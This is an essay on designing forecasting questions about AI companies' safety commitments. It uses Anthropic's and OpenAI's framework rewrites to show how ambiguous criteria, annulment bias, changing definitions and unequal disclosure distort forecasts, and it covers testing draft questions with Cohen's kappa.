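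Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, and its own protections fall short of theirs. Anthropic acknowledges that it often won't know enough to tell whether either situation applies. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That clarification did not restore the old promise, because it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing.

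Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite in the post announcing version 3.0: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. An executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

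Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Critics had relied on that impression. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that, in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees called it an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

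Karnofsky has the better argument about what the document allowed, but the critics are right about what Anthropic led people to expect. If a question is worded only as whether Anthropic will "break a promise", the resolver has to choose which of these two standards to apply.

More precise wordings give definite answers, but the answers differ depending on the wording. The table compares the removal of the pause commitment with a minor lapse in which Anthropic finished a round of safety evaluations three days after its policy's deadline. Anthropic admitted the lapse in October 2024.

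| Draft wording | Pause commitment removed | Evaluations three days late |
|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic break a safety promise? | Disputed | Disputed |
| Will Anthropic fail to do what the version then in force requires? | No | Yes |
| Will Anthropic remove or weaken a commitment in its policy? | Yes | No |
| Will Anthropic change its policy without publishing the new version? | No | No |
| Will Anthropic continue training when the 2023 version would have required a pause? | Depends on what it does next | No |

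If a question asks whether a company followed the version of its policy in force at the time, a trivial delay counts as a violation, but dropping the policy's best-known promise counts as a permitted revision. Companies can also revise a policy so that the same delay would no longer violate it. Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six in the same update that disclosed the late evaluations. California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to follow their frameworks but lets them change those frameworks openly.

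The LessWrong definition seems to give a Yes for the pause commitment, because Anthropic formally weakened it. However, a lenient resolver could object that the original wording doesn't contain "will", "shall" or "commit to". In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Anthropic later described the policy as containing "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. A definition based on particular verbs should therefore also cover anything the company has publicly called a commitment.

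Comparing texts can miss a weakening too. Anthropic notes that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent. If it had done so, the sentence about pausing could have stayed the same while requiring much less, so a question about a promise has to cover the definitions the promise depends on.

### The survey on OpenAI's risk scores

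A rewrite can also affect questions that aren't about promises. A survey by the website AI Digest on how AI would progress in 2025 included four questions about the risk scores that OpenAI gave its models under the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that 421 people took the survey between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025. Every question was optional, so fewer may have answered these four.

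Each question asked whether OpenAI would report, as of December 31, 2025, that a model had reached a certain score or higher before any safeguards ("pre-mitigation"). The research group Epoch AI published the median forecasts and final results.

| Risk area | Score needed for Yes | Median forecast | Status in May 2025 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes | Yes |
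| CBRN weapons | High | 30% | Expected to be ambiguous | Yes |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | Expected to be ambiguous | N/A |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes | Yes |

The two early answers came from models that OpenAI scored under the old framework. In January 2025, o3-mini reached Medium for autonomy but stayed at Low for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*. Deep Research, a tool for long research tasks, then reached Medium for cybersecurity.

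On April 15, OpenAI replaced the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would track only risks that met five criteria, including being measurable and causing harm that is instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

| Before April 2025 | After |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Biological and chemical capabilities; nuclear and radiological risks become a research topic |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
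| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy and self-replication become research topics |
| Persuasion | Removed; OpenAI handles it through other policies |
| Low, Medium, High and Critical | High and Critical |
| Preparedness Scorecard | Capabilities Reports |

The removal of persuasion drew the most attention. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. Under the LessWrong definition, this was probably reneging as well. The old framework barred the release of any model that still scored High in any of the four areas after safeguards (OpenAI, 2024, system card for the o1 models). After April, a High persuasion score no longer blocked a release under the framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the critical commentary on LessWrong, argues that some persuasion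 risks need a response from society, but that OpenAI should still track the severe ones.

In May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the CBRN and persuasion questions would resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked CBRN risks and no longer tracked persuasion. The persuasion question did, but the CBRN question resolved as Yes.

Epoch AI bases its explanation of the Yes answer on the old definition of High. A model met that definition if it gave anyone with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully better help in creating a CBRN threat. Epoch AI writes that GPT-5.2 seems to have met this standard.

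There is a good case for that decision, because the old and new thresholds were close. In February 2025, while the old framework still applied, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would put them at High. The new framework defines High for biology and chemistry in almost the same terms. Any one kind of CBRN threat was enough under the old framework, so a model that reached High for biology under the new one would also have reached High for CBRN under the old one. A No would have been harder to justify than a Yes, because a model that fell short of the new threshold might still have met the old one through nuclear or radiological risks, which OpenAI no longer scored.

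The argument against resolving Yes is that the question was about what OpenAI would report. After April, the company no longer reported pre-mitigation scores for CBRN, so a literal reader could have insisted on No or on annulment. Metaculus hosted the same question, and the forecast for Yes was 40% in one copy of the page, *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI* (2024), and 10% in another, *OpenAI flags high AI CBRN risk by 2025*.

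This decision affects the scores a lot. Someone who gave the median forecast on cybersecurity, autonomy and CBRN would have an average Brier score of 0.26 if CBRN resolved as Yes, 0.14 if it were annulled, and 0.12 if it resolved as No.

The two write-ups also differ on the baseline ratings for OpenAI's models. Binksmith and colleagues list o1-preview, the baseline model, as Low for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity. Epoch AI lists it as Medium for CBRN and Low for cybersecurity, which matches OpenAI's system card. Both write-ups correctly list it as Medium for persuasion and Low for autonomy.

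The error didn't change any results, because each question stated the required score. The write-up from May introduces the questions as asking whether scores would "exceed those reported for o1-preview". If the questions had used only that wording, a resolver who trusted the write-up's baselines would have required High for cybersecurity and only Medium for CBRN. Question writers should copy a baseline from the original document and state the required level.

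### How annulment skews a forecast

The persuasion question was not scored because OpenAI changed its framework. If a question is more likely to be annulled under one outcome than the other, its forecast will be biased even if every forecaster is honest.

Suppose a question asks whether Company X will weaken its promise to have outsiders test its models, and a forecaster thinks this is 40% likely. Companies often weaken promises as part of larger rewrites, which can make old and new clauses hard to compare. The forecaster therefore expects a 50% chance that the resolver will annul the question if the company weakens the promise, and a 5% chance if it doesn't.

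| | Chance | Chance that the question is scored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company X weakens the promise | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Company X doesn't weaken it | 60% | 95% | 57% |

The question has a 77% chance of being scored. Since she earns a score only in those cases, her best forecast is

0.20 / 0.77 = 26%.

A reader who sees 26% will think that Company X is much less likely to weaken its promise than the forecaster actually believes. The gap grows quickly as annulment becomes more likely after a weakening:

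| Chance of annulment if the company weakens the promise | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| 5% | 40% |
| 25% | 34% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 95% | 3% |

Annulment causes no bias when it is equally likely whether the question would have resolved yes or no, as it might be if the forecasting platform shut down. A reader can't correct the forecast using only the overall chance of annulment, which is 23% in this example. She would also need to know that 20 of those 23 percentage points come from cases in which the company weakened its promise.

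The bias can also run in the other direction. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions in the AI Digest survey could resolve Yes as soon as a model reached Medium, but No only at the end of the year. OpenAI abolished the Medium level in April. If its models had reached Medium a few months later, both questions might have gone unresolved.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a model has a 60% chance of reaching Medium during the year, with 30% before April and 30% later. He also thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will abolish the level in April, which would annul the question if it were still open. The question then has a 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 45% chance of resolving Yes and a 0.40 × 0.5 = 20% chance of resolving No. Because an annulled question isn't scored, his best forecast is 0.45 / 0.65, or 69%, instead of 60%.

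### Preparing for a rewrite

A question writer can decide beforehand how a question will resolve if the company changes its framework. Four precautions would have prevented most of the problems in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases.

The writer should save the whole document, and any others it relies on for definitions, on the day the question opens. A question shouldn't depend on someone else keeping a copy, even though Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy on its website and the AGORA archive has a copy of OpenAI's 2023 framework. Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but lists none for version 3.0, the most important change, so anyone checking that change has to compare the old and new texts.

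A question should quote the clause itself, because summaries of the same commitment can differ in ways that affect the answer. The sentence in PC Gamer covers only training, while Firstpost described a commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". If a company dropped its promise to pause training but kept its promise to delay releases, the two versions could lead to different answers.

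**Questions should include a rule for mapping old categories to new ones.** Nobody could have listed OpenAI's new categories in 2024, but the survey could have specified, for example, that a new category replaces an old one if it covers at least one of the same threats and its threshold is no easier to reach. Under that rule, a High score for biology would count as a Yes on CBRN. A No should have a separate rule, because a model could stay below the new threshold and still pose a nuclear risk that the company no longer scores.

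**A question should specify how it resolves if the company deletes the relevant text.** If the question is about a company's promises, deleting one should count as weakening it. If it is about a risk score, such as OpenAI's score for persuasion, the simplest rule is that the question resolves No if the category is deleted, and its title asks whether OpenAI will "report" a High score. The forecast will then partly reflect the chance that OpenAI stops scoring persuasion, but every forecast will get a score. A second question on whether OpenAI will drop the category would let readers judge the size of that effect.

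The writer also needs a rule for exceptions that a company has written into its framework. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. Using that exception would not break a promise, but it could lower the level of protection. Whether OpenAI uses the exception would also make a good separate question, because the public acknowledgment would be easy to find.

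The two questions below apply these precautions to an invented clause in Company X's framework. One question is about what the company promises, and the other is about what it does. Both quote the clause from an archived version dated January 4, 2027: "We will not release a model that reaches High capability in biology until an outside group has tested its safeguards." The archived version also defines High capability.

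| Part | The promise | The practice |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Will Company X weaken or remove its promise of outside safeguard tests before 2028? | Will public evidence before July 1, 2028, show that Company X released a model in 2027 without the outside safeguard tests it had promised in January? |
| Resolution criteria | Yes if, at any time after the question opens and before January 1, 2028, the framework in force permits a release that the quoted clause would have barred. Otherwise No. | Yes if public evidence before July 1, 2028, shows that in 2027 Company X released a model that met the archived definition of High, and that no outside group had tested its safeguards beforehand. Otherwise No. |
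| If the company deletes the clause | Yes, unless another official policy in force contains an equal or stronger promise | The archived clause still applies |
| If it redefines High | Yes if the new definition is harder for a model to meet | The archived definition still applies |
| If it adds an exception | Yes, even if it never uses the exception | A release under the exception counts |
| If it stops rating its models | Yes, unless it now requires outside tests for every release | A published finding by an outside evaluator can show that a model met the definition |
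| What doesn't count | Changes of wording that permit no new releases; stronger promises elsewhere in the framework | A test that began before the release and ended after it, if the company disclosed this and delayed public access until the end |

The row on stronger promises matters because rewrites often add promises as well as remove them. When Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, it also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and outside reviews of some of them. A resolver shouldn't have to weigh new promises against old ones, even though someone could reasonably think version 3.0 was an improvement overall.

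If Company X did in 2027 what Anthropic did in 2026, the question about the promise would resolve Yes within days. The question about the practice would stay open until there was evidence of how the company behaved without the promise. This question is also harder to resolve, because a company that stops promising outside tests may also stop reporting them.

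## Making answers comparable across companies and years

A question about Company X's promise of outside tests covers one company in one year. Most readers also want to know whether its rivals did better and whether the company has improved since last year. Those comparisons only work if a "yes" means the same thing for each company and each year.

Suppose a writer asks every year whether each of several companies will publish an outside tester's report on its flagship model. She has to keep five things fixed.

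| Keep fixed | A change that spoils the comparison |
|---|---|
| The act | Company X has to publish the full report, while Company Y only has to state that a test took place |
| The threshold | The test must cover two areas of risk in 2027 and three in 2028 |
| The type of source | A company's own system card settles one answer and an outside audit settles another |
| The length of the window | One question covers twelve months and the next covers eighteen |
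| Who counts | "Leading companies" means three firms in 2027 and eight in 2028 |

The window of a question with a fixed deadline gets shorter every day, which is easy to overlook. If a company has a 10% chance each year of dropping a promise, the chance that it does so before 2032 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, at the start of 2027. At the start of 2030, if the company has kept the promise, the chance is only 19%. Someone who saw only the two forecasts might think the company had become more reliable. The writer can avoid this by asking every January about the next twelve months.

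### A list of companies or a rule

A question writer can name the companies or state a rule for which ones count. A list of names is easy to apply, but it goes out of date. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters gave about an even chance that, before 2030, at least two new companies would become leading labs within two years of their founding. FutureSearch already tracks several newcomers, including Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs, founded in late 2025, and Discovery Loop, founded in August 2026.

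*AI safety forecasting questions* instead defines a "leading lab" as one that, in the last two years, has done a training run with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest run ever at the time. If the record is 10²⁷ operations, a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ qualifies. It then remains a leading lab for two years, even if a rival raises the record to 10²⁸ a month later, because the rule compares each run with the record at the time of that run.

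The exact cutoff for computing power greatly affects how many companies count. Four companies met the definition of a frontier lab in Metaculus' question about a joint statement when it opened in 2023. A cutoff about ten times lower would have added Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face, at least doubling the list. Forecasters also have to guess how many companies will meet a definition. *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023) is a separate question about that number, and the estimate was six with less than two months left.

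In this invented example, a list of companies and a rule for choosing them cover the same companies at first but different ones later. The question is whether every leading company has a published safety framework at the end of the year. In 2026, Companies A, B, C and D are on the list and meet the rule. During 2027, Company C buys Company D and extends its own framework to D's models. A new company, E, trains a model large enough to meet the rule but publishes no framework.

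| | End of 2026, list or rule | End of 2027, list | End of 2027, rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company D | No | Yes, as part of C | No longer separate |
| Company E | Did not exist | Not on the list | No |
| Companies with a framework | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Does every company have one? | No | Yes | No |

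Both answers are correct. The list shows an improvement because all the models from the original four companies now come under a framework, while the rule shows none because a leading company still lacks one. A list is better for tracking whether particular companies change their behavior, and a rule is better for tracking the state of the industry.

A question can also use a past event to define its list of companies. RyanBeck (2023), in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies in advance*, asked how many of the companies that had published safety policies before the UK's AI summit would say before 2025 that they intended to follow a G7 code of conduct. The answer was one. Another Metaculus question asks how many of the top AI labs of 2026 will mention animal welfare in their models' guidelines at the end of 2034. No new companies can join that group, but several of its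 members could merge or close in eight years.

Questions therefore need a rule for mergers too. In Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), the successor to a listed organization counts as that organization. Similarly, in Manifold's *DeepSeek will have the best language model in the world*, if another organization absorbs DeepSeek, that organization's models count instead. Read literally, this rule could make the question resolve Yes because of Gemini if Google bought DeepSeek. The issue arose on Manifold in 2026, in a market that included xAI selling shares to the public as a possible event. After xAI merged with SpaceX, a trader asked whether SpaceX's share sale would count, and the market's creator ruled that it would.

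That ruling is reasonable, but the company that had gone public was much larger than the one in the title. For questions about safety practices, it is better to follow the staff who train the models than the company's name. The writer should also decide whether two listed companies that merge count as one or two, since that changes any percentage.

### Question groups and yearly series

A question group can compare several companies over the same period, as with the board risk committees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It can also compare several dates, but one word in the title changes what the dates mean. Metaculus has two date-based groups about a US-China treaty on AI regulation.

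| | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the two countries sign a treaty before this year? | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Will they be party to one in this year? | 16% | 25% | – |

In a "before" group, the probabilities can only stay level or rise as the dates get later, because a treaty signed before 2030 was also signed before 2040. The rise from 26% before 2030 to 40% before 2035 and 50% before 2040 therefore doesn't show growing optimism. If there is no treaty before 2030, the forecasts imply a 19% chance (14/74) of one in the next five years. If there is still none before 2035, the chance for the following five years is 17% (10/60). So the forecasters expected the pace to stay about the same or slow slightly.

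In an "in" group, each date is a separate question, so the probability can rise or fall from one date to the next. The treaty groups also cover different acts, since a country can sign a treaty without ever becoming a party to it, or can withdraw.

For safety practices, "in" is usually better, because companies can drop a practice as well as adopt one. A yearly series works the same way, except that the writer opens each question when its year begins, so that forecasters get the same amount of notice each time. A forecast for 2030 made in 2026 relies mostly on long-term trends, while one made in January 2030 can draw on recent company announcements.

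### The lab with no safety team

One Metaculus question group has the short label "Leading Lab No Safety", and its full title is about whether any leading lab will have "no internal safety team in the following years". Metaculus showed the first row of forecasts below in September 2025 and the second in mid-2026.

| | 2026 | 2030 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 64% | 37% | 20% |
| Mid-2026 | Resolved Yes | 28% | 20% |

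Each later date needs a separate question about that year. If the group had asked whether such a lab would exist at any time before each date, the Yes for 2026 would have settled the other two questions. The Metaculus question *Will a Fields medalist have spent at least a year trying AI* uses the same three dates and asks about safety research "before the following years". The answer for 2026 was No, and the forecasts for 2030 and 2036 are both 90%.

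The question about safety teams probably comes from *AI safety forecasting questions*, which asks whether at least one leading lab will have no internal safety team "by 2026/2030/2034/2045". Under a strict reading, "by" would make the answers cumulative, so replacing it with "in" changed the question's meaning.

The title and the result don't identify the lab that had no team. The reported disbanding of OpenAI's preparedness team can't explain the Yes, because Metaculus resolved the question before the Financial Times published that report. If "leading" means what it did in the original list, a company with a hundredth of the record computing power could have produced the Yes, and many readers would not call such a company leading.

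The term "safety team" is just as open to interpretation. One company might spread forty safety researchers across its product groups and have no safety team, while another might give the name to three people who filter spam. Outsiders would struggle to check either case. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, had to rely on a rough estimate of how many people AI companies employ to work on safety.

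It's tempting to read the falling forecasts as a prediction that companies will become more responsible. They could equally reflect a change in who counts. Suppose every leading lab has a 10% chance of having no safety team, independently of the others:

| Number of leading labs | Chance that at least one has no safety team |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 2 | 19% |

These figures are close to the forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2036. Forecasters who thought only two or three companies would still be able to afford the largest training runs could have given roughly those numbers without expecting any company to change. There's no sign that the actual forecasters reasoned this way, but the forecasts alone can't rule it out.

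The original list also suggests asking how many leading labs will have no safety team, which is more informative than asking whether any will lack one. A second question about how many leading labs there are would let readers calculate the share without a safety team.

### Changing a definition partway through

The writer of a long-running series will eventually want to correct one of its definitions. Parallel Forecast, which produced the list of six common failures, also built a dictionary of AI terms for question writers to share. Its *Guidelines* adopt semantic versioning, the numbering system programmers use to show whether a new release still works with older code.

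Each dictionary entry should have a definition, some examples that meet it and some that don't. A question writer adds a tag such as "ai-dict-v0.0.4", and the question keeps that version's definitions even if the dictionary changes later. If she leaves out the version number, the question uses the latest stable release, and forecasters may find that a term no longer means what it did when they made their forecasts. A writer who wants her own definition of a term marks it with the symbol ^, so that nobody assumes the standard one applies. The dictionary had reached version 0.3.0, which its makers still described as unstable.

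Semantic versioning raises the first number when a change breaks compatibility, the second when it adds something compatible, and the third when it only corrects an error. The same distinction can show when to start a new series. For example, a definition of a safety team might require at least three full-time staff.

| Change | New version | The series |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelled word | 1.0.1 | Continues |
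| Add a ruling on staff who work abroad, which affects no past answer | 1.1.0 | Continues, with a note |
| Require ten staff instead of three | 2.0.0 | Starts again |

To decide whether a new definition requires a new series, the writer can answer every past question again using that definition. She should start a new series if any answer would change, if the old evidence isn't good enough to tell, or if the new definition would move current forecasts by more than a point or two.

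When a definition changes, it helps to use both the old and new versions for a year. If seven of nine companies have a safety team under the old definition and four do under the new one, readers will know the drop comes from the change in definition. Question writers can do this with their own definitions but often can't with a company's. For example, when OpenAI stopped scoring persuasion, it published no final year of scores under both frameworks.

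### The AGI Readiness Index

Sometimes what people want to compare is too broad for one question. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) describes how Metaculus tries to address this by combining forecasts on several questions into a single number between −100 and 100. The first index, the AGI Readiness Index, is about how prepared the world will be if artificial general intelligence arrives in 2030.

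The questions came from a workshop in November 2024 at The Curve, a conference about AI. Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and choose three questions to ask an oracle about the world just before then. They criticized and defended one another's proposals, and each then had ten points to distribute. Eight questions emerged. Two tied for first place:

- whether legislation will require compliance with responsible scaling policies, third-party audits and transparency
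- whether there will be a public list of AI safety incidents

Participants disagreed about how likely each outcome was, how closely the questions were related, and what readiness meant. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* invites readers to dispute the weights and suggest missing questions. When it launched, one question about a global treaty to distribute the benefits of AI was still unfinished.

Each question's weight also has a sign, because a Yes can be bad news. For example, a Yes to the index's question about a frontier model released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation should lower the index. A simple way to convert forecasts to the index's scale is to count a good outcome as 100 and a bad one as −100, so a probability p of the good outcome contributes 200p − 100. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance of such a release, which would contribute −50, and an 11% chance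 that every frontier lab would be collaborating on safety research, which would contribute −78. With equal weights, those two questions alone would put readiness at −64.

A writer could build a similar index for companies. This example has three questions about invented companies, and a Yes to any of them is good news.

| Question | Weight | Company X | Company Y | Company Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
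| Can staff take safety concerns to the board? | 5 | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Will an outside tester publish a full report on the flagship model? | 3 | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Will an evaluator confirm that the company reviews 95% of its agents' actions? | 2 | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Index | | +30 | +10 | +16 |
| Index if the last weight is 4 | | +12 | +15 | +10 |

With the original weights, Company X ranks first and Company Y last. Doubling the weight on agent monitoring puts Company Y first, even though the forecasts stay the same. Company Y overtakes Company Z when that weight passes 3 and Company X when it passes about 3.7. Anyone who publishes a ranking like this should also publish the range of weights over which it holds.

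The main argument for indexes is that they let people forecast something they care about without first agreeing on a strict definition. Each component still has its own criteria and can be resolved unambiguously. An index also separates disagreement about what will happen, which affects the forecasts, from disagreement about what matters, which affects the weights. Hickman says the weights can come from a measure such as value of information or be completely "vibes-based".

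The first objection to an index is that averaging can hide opposite changes. The index can stay at zero all year while the outlook for incident reporting improves and the outlook for outside testing collapses. Averaging also lets strengths offset weaknesses, so Company X can make up for barely monitoring its agents by having an excellent process for staff complaints. Related questions cause double counting. If one new law required audits, transparency and a public list of incidents, several components would move together and the index would count each as a separate improvement.

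An index is more useful for following one company, or the whole world, over several years than for ranking companies. If the weights stay fixed, any change in the index comes from a change in the forecasts, and readers can look up which ones moved. In a ranking, the order may depend on a weight that someone chose with little thought. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's grades, the index also has no reviewers who might notice that something important is missing.

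### When openness looks like failure

The comparison can still be unfair if every company faces the same question, because some disclose much more than others. Suppose Company X has a 20% chance of a serious safety failure next year and Company Y has a 60% chance. Company X publishes 90% of its failures and Company Y only 10%. In a question group about publicly confirmed failures, the forecasts should be

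Company X: 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%

Company Y: 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%.

Company Y is three times as likely to have a failure but looks three times as safe. Questions about good practices have the opposite bias. If a checklist counts missing evidence as a No, a company that publishes less scores worse for the same work. An index that combines failures and good practices has both biases, which may not cancel out.

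*AI safety forecasting questions* partly addresses this problem by asking some questions in two versions, one about what happens and one about what is public. For example, it asks how many AI labs will have let the Alignment Research Center's evaluation project, now METR, examine a model before its commercial release, and then how many will "publicly be known" to have done so. It marks only the second version as suitable for a tournament. It does the same with a limit on the size of training runs, asking first about a de facto agreement among leading US labs and then about a public one. The difference between the forecasts in each pair shows how much forecasters think will happen without the public knowing.

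A writer can also offer three answers instead of two. Suppose an audit would confirm a clean year 75% of the time at Company X but only 10% of the time at Company Y.

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a failure | 18% | 6% |
| Evidence that there was none | 60% | 4% |
| No good evidence either way | 22% | 90% |

The 6% looks much less reassuring next to the 90%. The question can resolve to any of the three answers, so forecasters get a score whatever happens, and the criteria have to define what counts as good evidence that nothing went wrong.

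Tables of results also need a separate column for unknowns. Suppose that in 2027, evidence shows that four of nine companies have outsiders test their models before release and that one doesn't, but there is no evidence about the other four. The true share is between 44% (4/9) and 89% (8/9). Counting the unknowns as No gives 44%, while leaving them out gives 80% (4/5), which is probably too high because a company that skips outside tests has little reason to mention it.

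If a new law then makes most of the silent companies answer, the count for 2028 might be five Yes, three No and one unknown. The number of companies known to skip outside tests would have tripled, perhaps without any company changing what it does. If the unknowns were shown separately, readers would see that the possible range for the share of Yes answers had narrowed to 56–67%, which is within the range for 2027.

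## Testing a draft before publication

A question writer is a poor judge of her own criteria, because she already knows what she meant. She can find many of the gaps with a test that takes an afternoon:

1. Apply the criteria to past cases.
2. Invent awkward future cases.
3. Have at least two people who didn't help with the draft resolve all the cases, working separately.
4. Rewrite the criteria wherever the readers split, then test again with new cases.

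### Past cases and invented ones

A question writer can test the draft "Will the company announce a safety-related pause of at least one month in training an unreleased model in 2027?" against four past cases from 2026.

| Past case | Would it have counted? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI stops one kind of training for two weeks | No, because it was too short |
| OpenAI keeps its largest planned run on hold | Unclear, because the run hadn't started |
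| Anthropic stops its higher-risk training environments for "several weeks" | Unclear, because that might be less than a month and other training continued |
| Anthropic freezes changes to its environments for a month of repairs | Unclear, because training could continue and the reason was partly maintenance |

The writer could add that a pause means stopping all training of at least one model, and that a delayed start doesn't count. All four cases would then resolve No. The question would be clear, but it might be too strict, since nothing in the year when companies began to pause would have counted.

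Testing a draft on past cases can also reveal that it doesn't name a source. In April 2026 Kalshi ran a market called "What will be the top AI model this month?" The contract for one Claude model paid out if that model was "top-ranked" on the morning of April 30, but the rule didn't say in which ranking. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of AI betting strategies, excluded the market for that reason. Anyone who had tried the rule on a day in March would have had to ask which ranking to look up.

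For invented cases, the writer can change one feature of a clear case at a time, such as the length, the cause or the evidence:

- The company trains at a tenth of its normal speed for six weeks.
- It stops for 20 days, resumes for two, and stops for another 20.
- A government orders the pause.
- The pause starts on December 15, 2027, and ends in February.
- The company stops for safety reasons, then abandons the model three weeks later because it would cost too much to run.

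Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, describe a market that needed this kind of test. Traders on Polymarket bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed over whether an outfit without a tie or a matching set was a suit. The market resolved No after a vote, which angered many who had bet on Yes. Showing ten people a few photographs of borderline outfits before the market opened would probably have revealed the disagreement.

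### Giving the cases to readers

Each reader should get the title, the criteria and a short description of each case, including the evidence that would be public. For each case, they answer Yes, No or "can't tell" and copy out the phrase that decided their answer. The draft fails if both readers answer "can't tell", even though they agree.

The two people testing a draft shouldn't discuss the cases until both have finished. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three language models resolve 1,189 questions from Kalshi. A vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83% of the time. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76%, because some models abandoned correct answers in response to confident models that disagreed. People may behave differently, but answering separately takes no extra work.

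If possible, the person who will resolve the question should take the test too, because readers may agree on an interpretation that the resolver doesn't share. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market about Iran whose price fell almost to zero because traders agreed that a rescue operation for an American F-15E fighter jet didn't meet the criteria, but the market resolved the other way.

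### Cohen's kappa

Two readers who answered at random would still agree on some cases. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are two tests with 50 cases each:

| | Balanced cases | Mostly No |
|---|---|---|
| Both say Yes | 18 | 1 |
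| Both say No | 22 | 45 |
| Only the first reader says Yes | 6 | 2 |
| Only the second reader says Yes | 4 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.29 |

In the balanced test, the readers agree on 40 cases out of 50, or 80%. The first says Yes to 24 cases (48%) and the second to 22 (44%). If their answers were unrelated, they would both say Yes 0.48 × 0.44 = 21% of the time and both say No 0.52 × 0.56 = 29% of the time, so chance agreement is about 50%. Kappa is then

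(0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

The other test has higher raw agreement but a much lower kappa, because two readers who nearly always say No will agree whatever the criteria are. This can easily happen with questions about rare safety failures. The writer should therefore include enough cases that she expects to resolve Yes, even if a Yes is unlikely in reality.

A kappa of 0.60 is too low for publication. The writer should read the ten disagreements and sort them by the phrases the readers copied out. A six-four split in who said Yes suggests that the readers are interpreting one or more things differently. If the first reader had said Yes in all ten, he might just be more lenient about one threshold. If seven of the ten disagreements are about whether a slowdown counts as a pause, one ruling could settle all seven, which would raise agreement to 94% and kappa to about 0.88.

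That improvement would somewhat overstate how well the ruling works, because she wrote it to fit those seven cases. She needs to test it on new cases, preferably with new readers. A reasonable target is a kappa above 0.8 on the new cases, with no disagreement on any case that is likely to happen. If she still misses that target after two rewrites, she should choose a different outcome or leave the judgment to a named panel.

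She picked hard cases on purpose, so the 20% split rate (10 of 50) overstates the chance that the question will end in a dispute. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the real outcome will be as awkward as these cases, the chance of a split is about 2%. The kappa is also imprecise. With 50 cases, a measured value of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.8.

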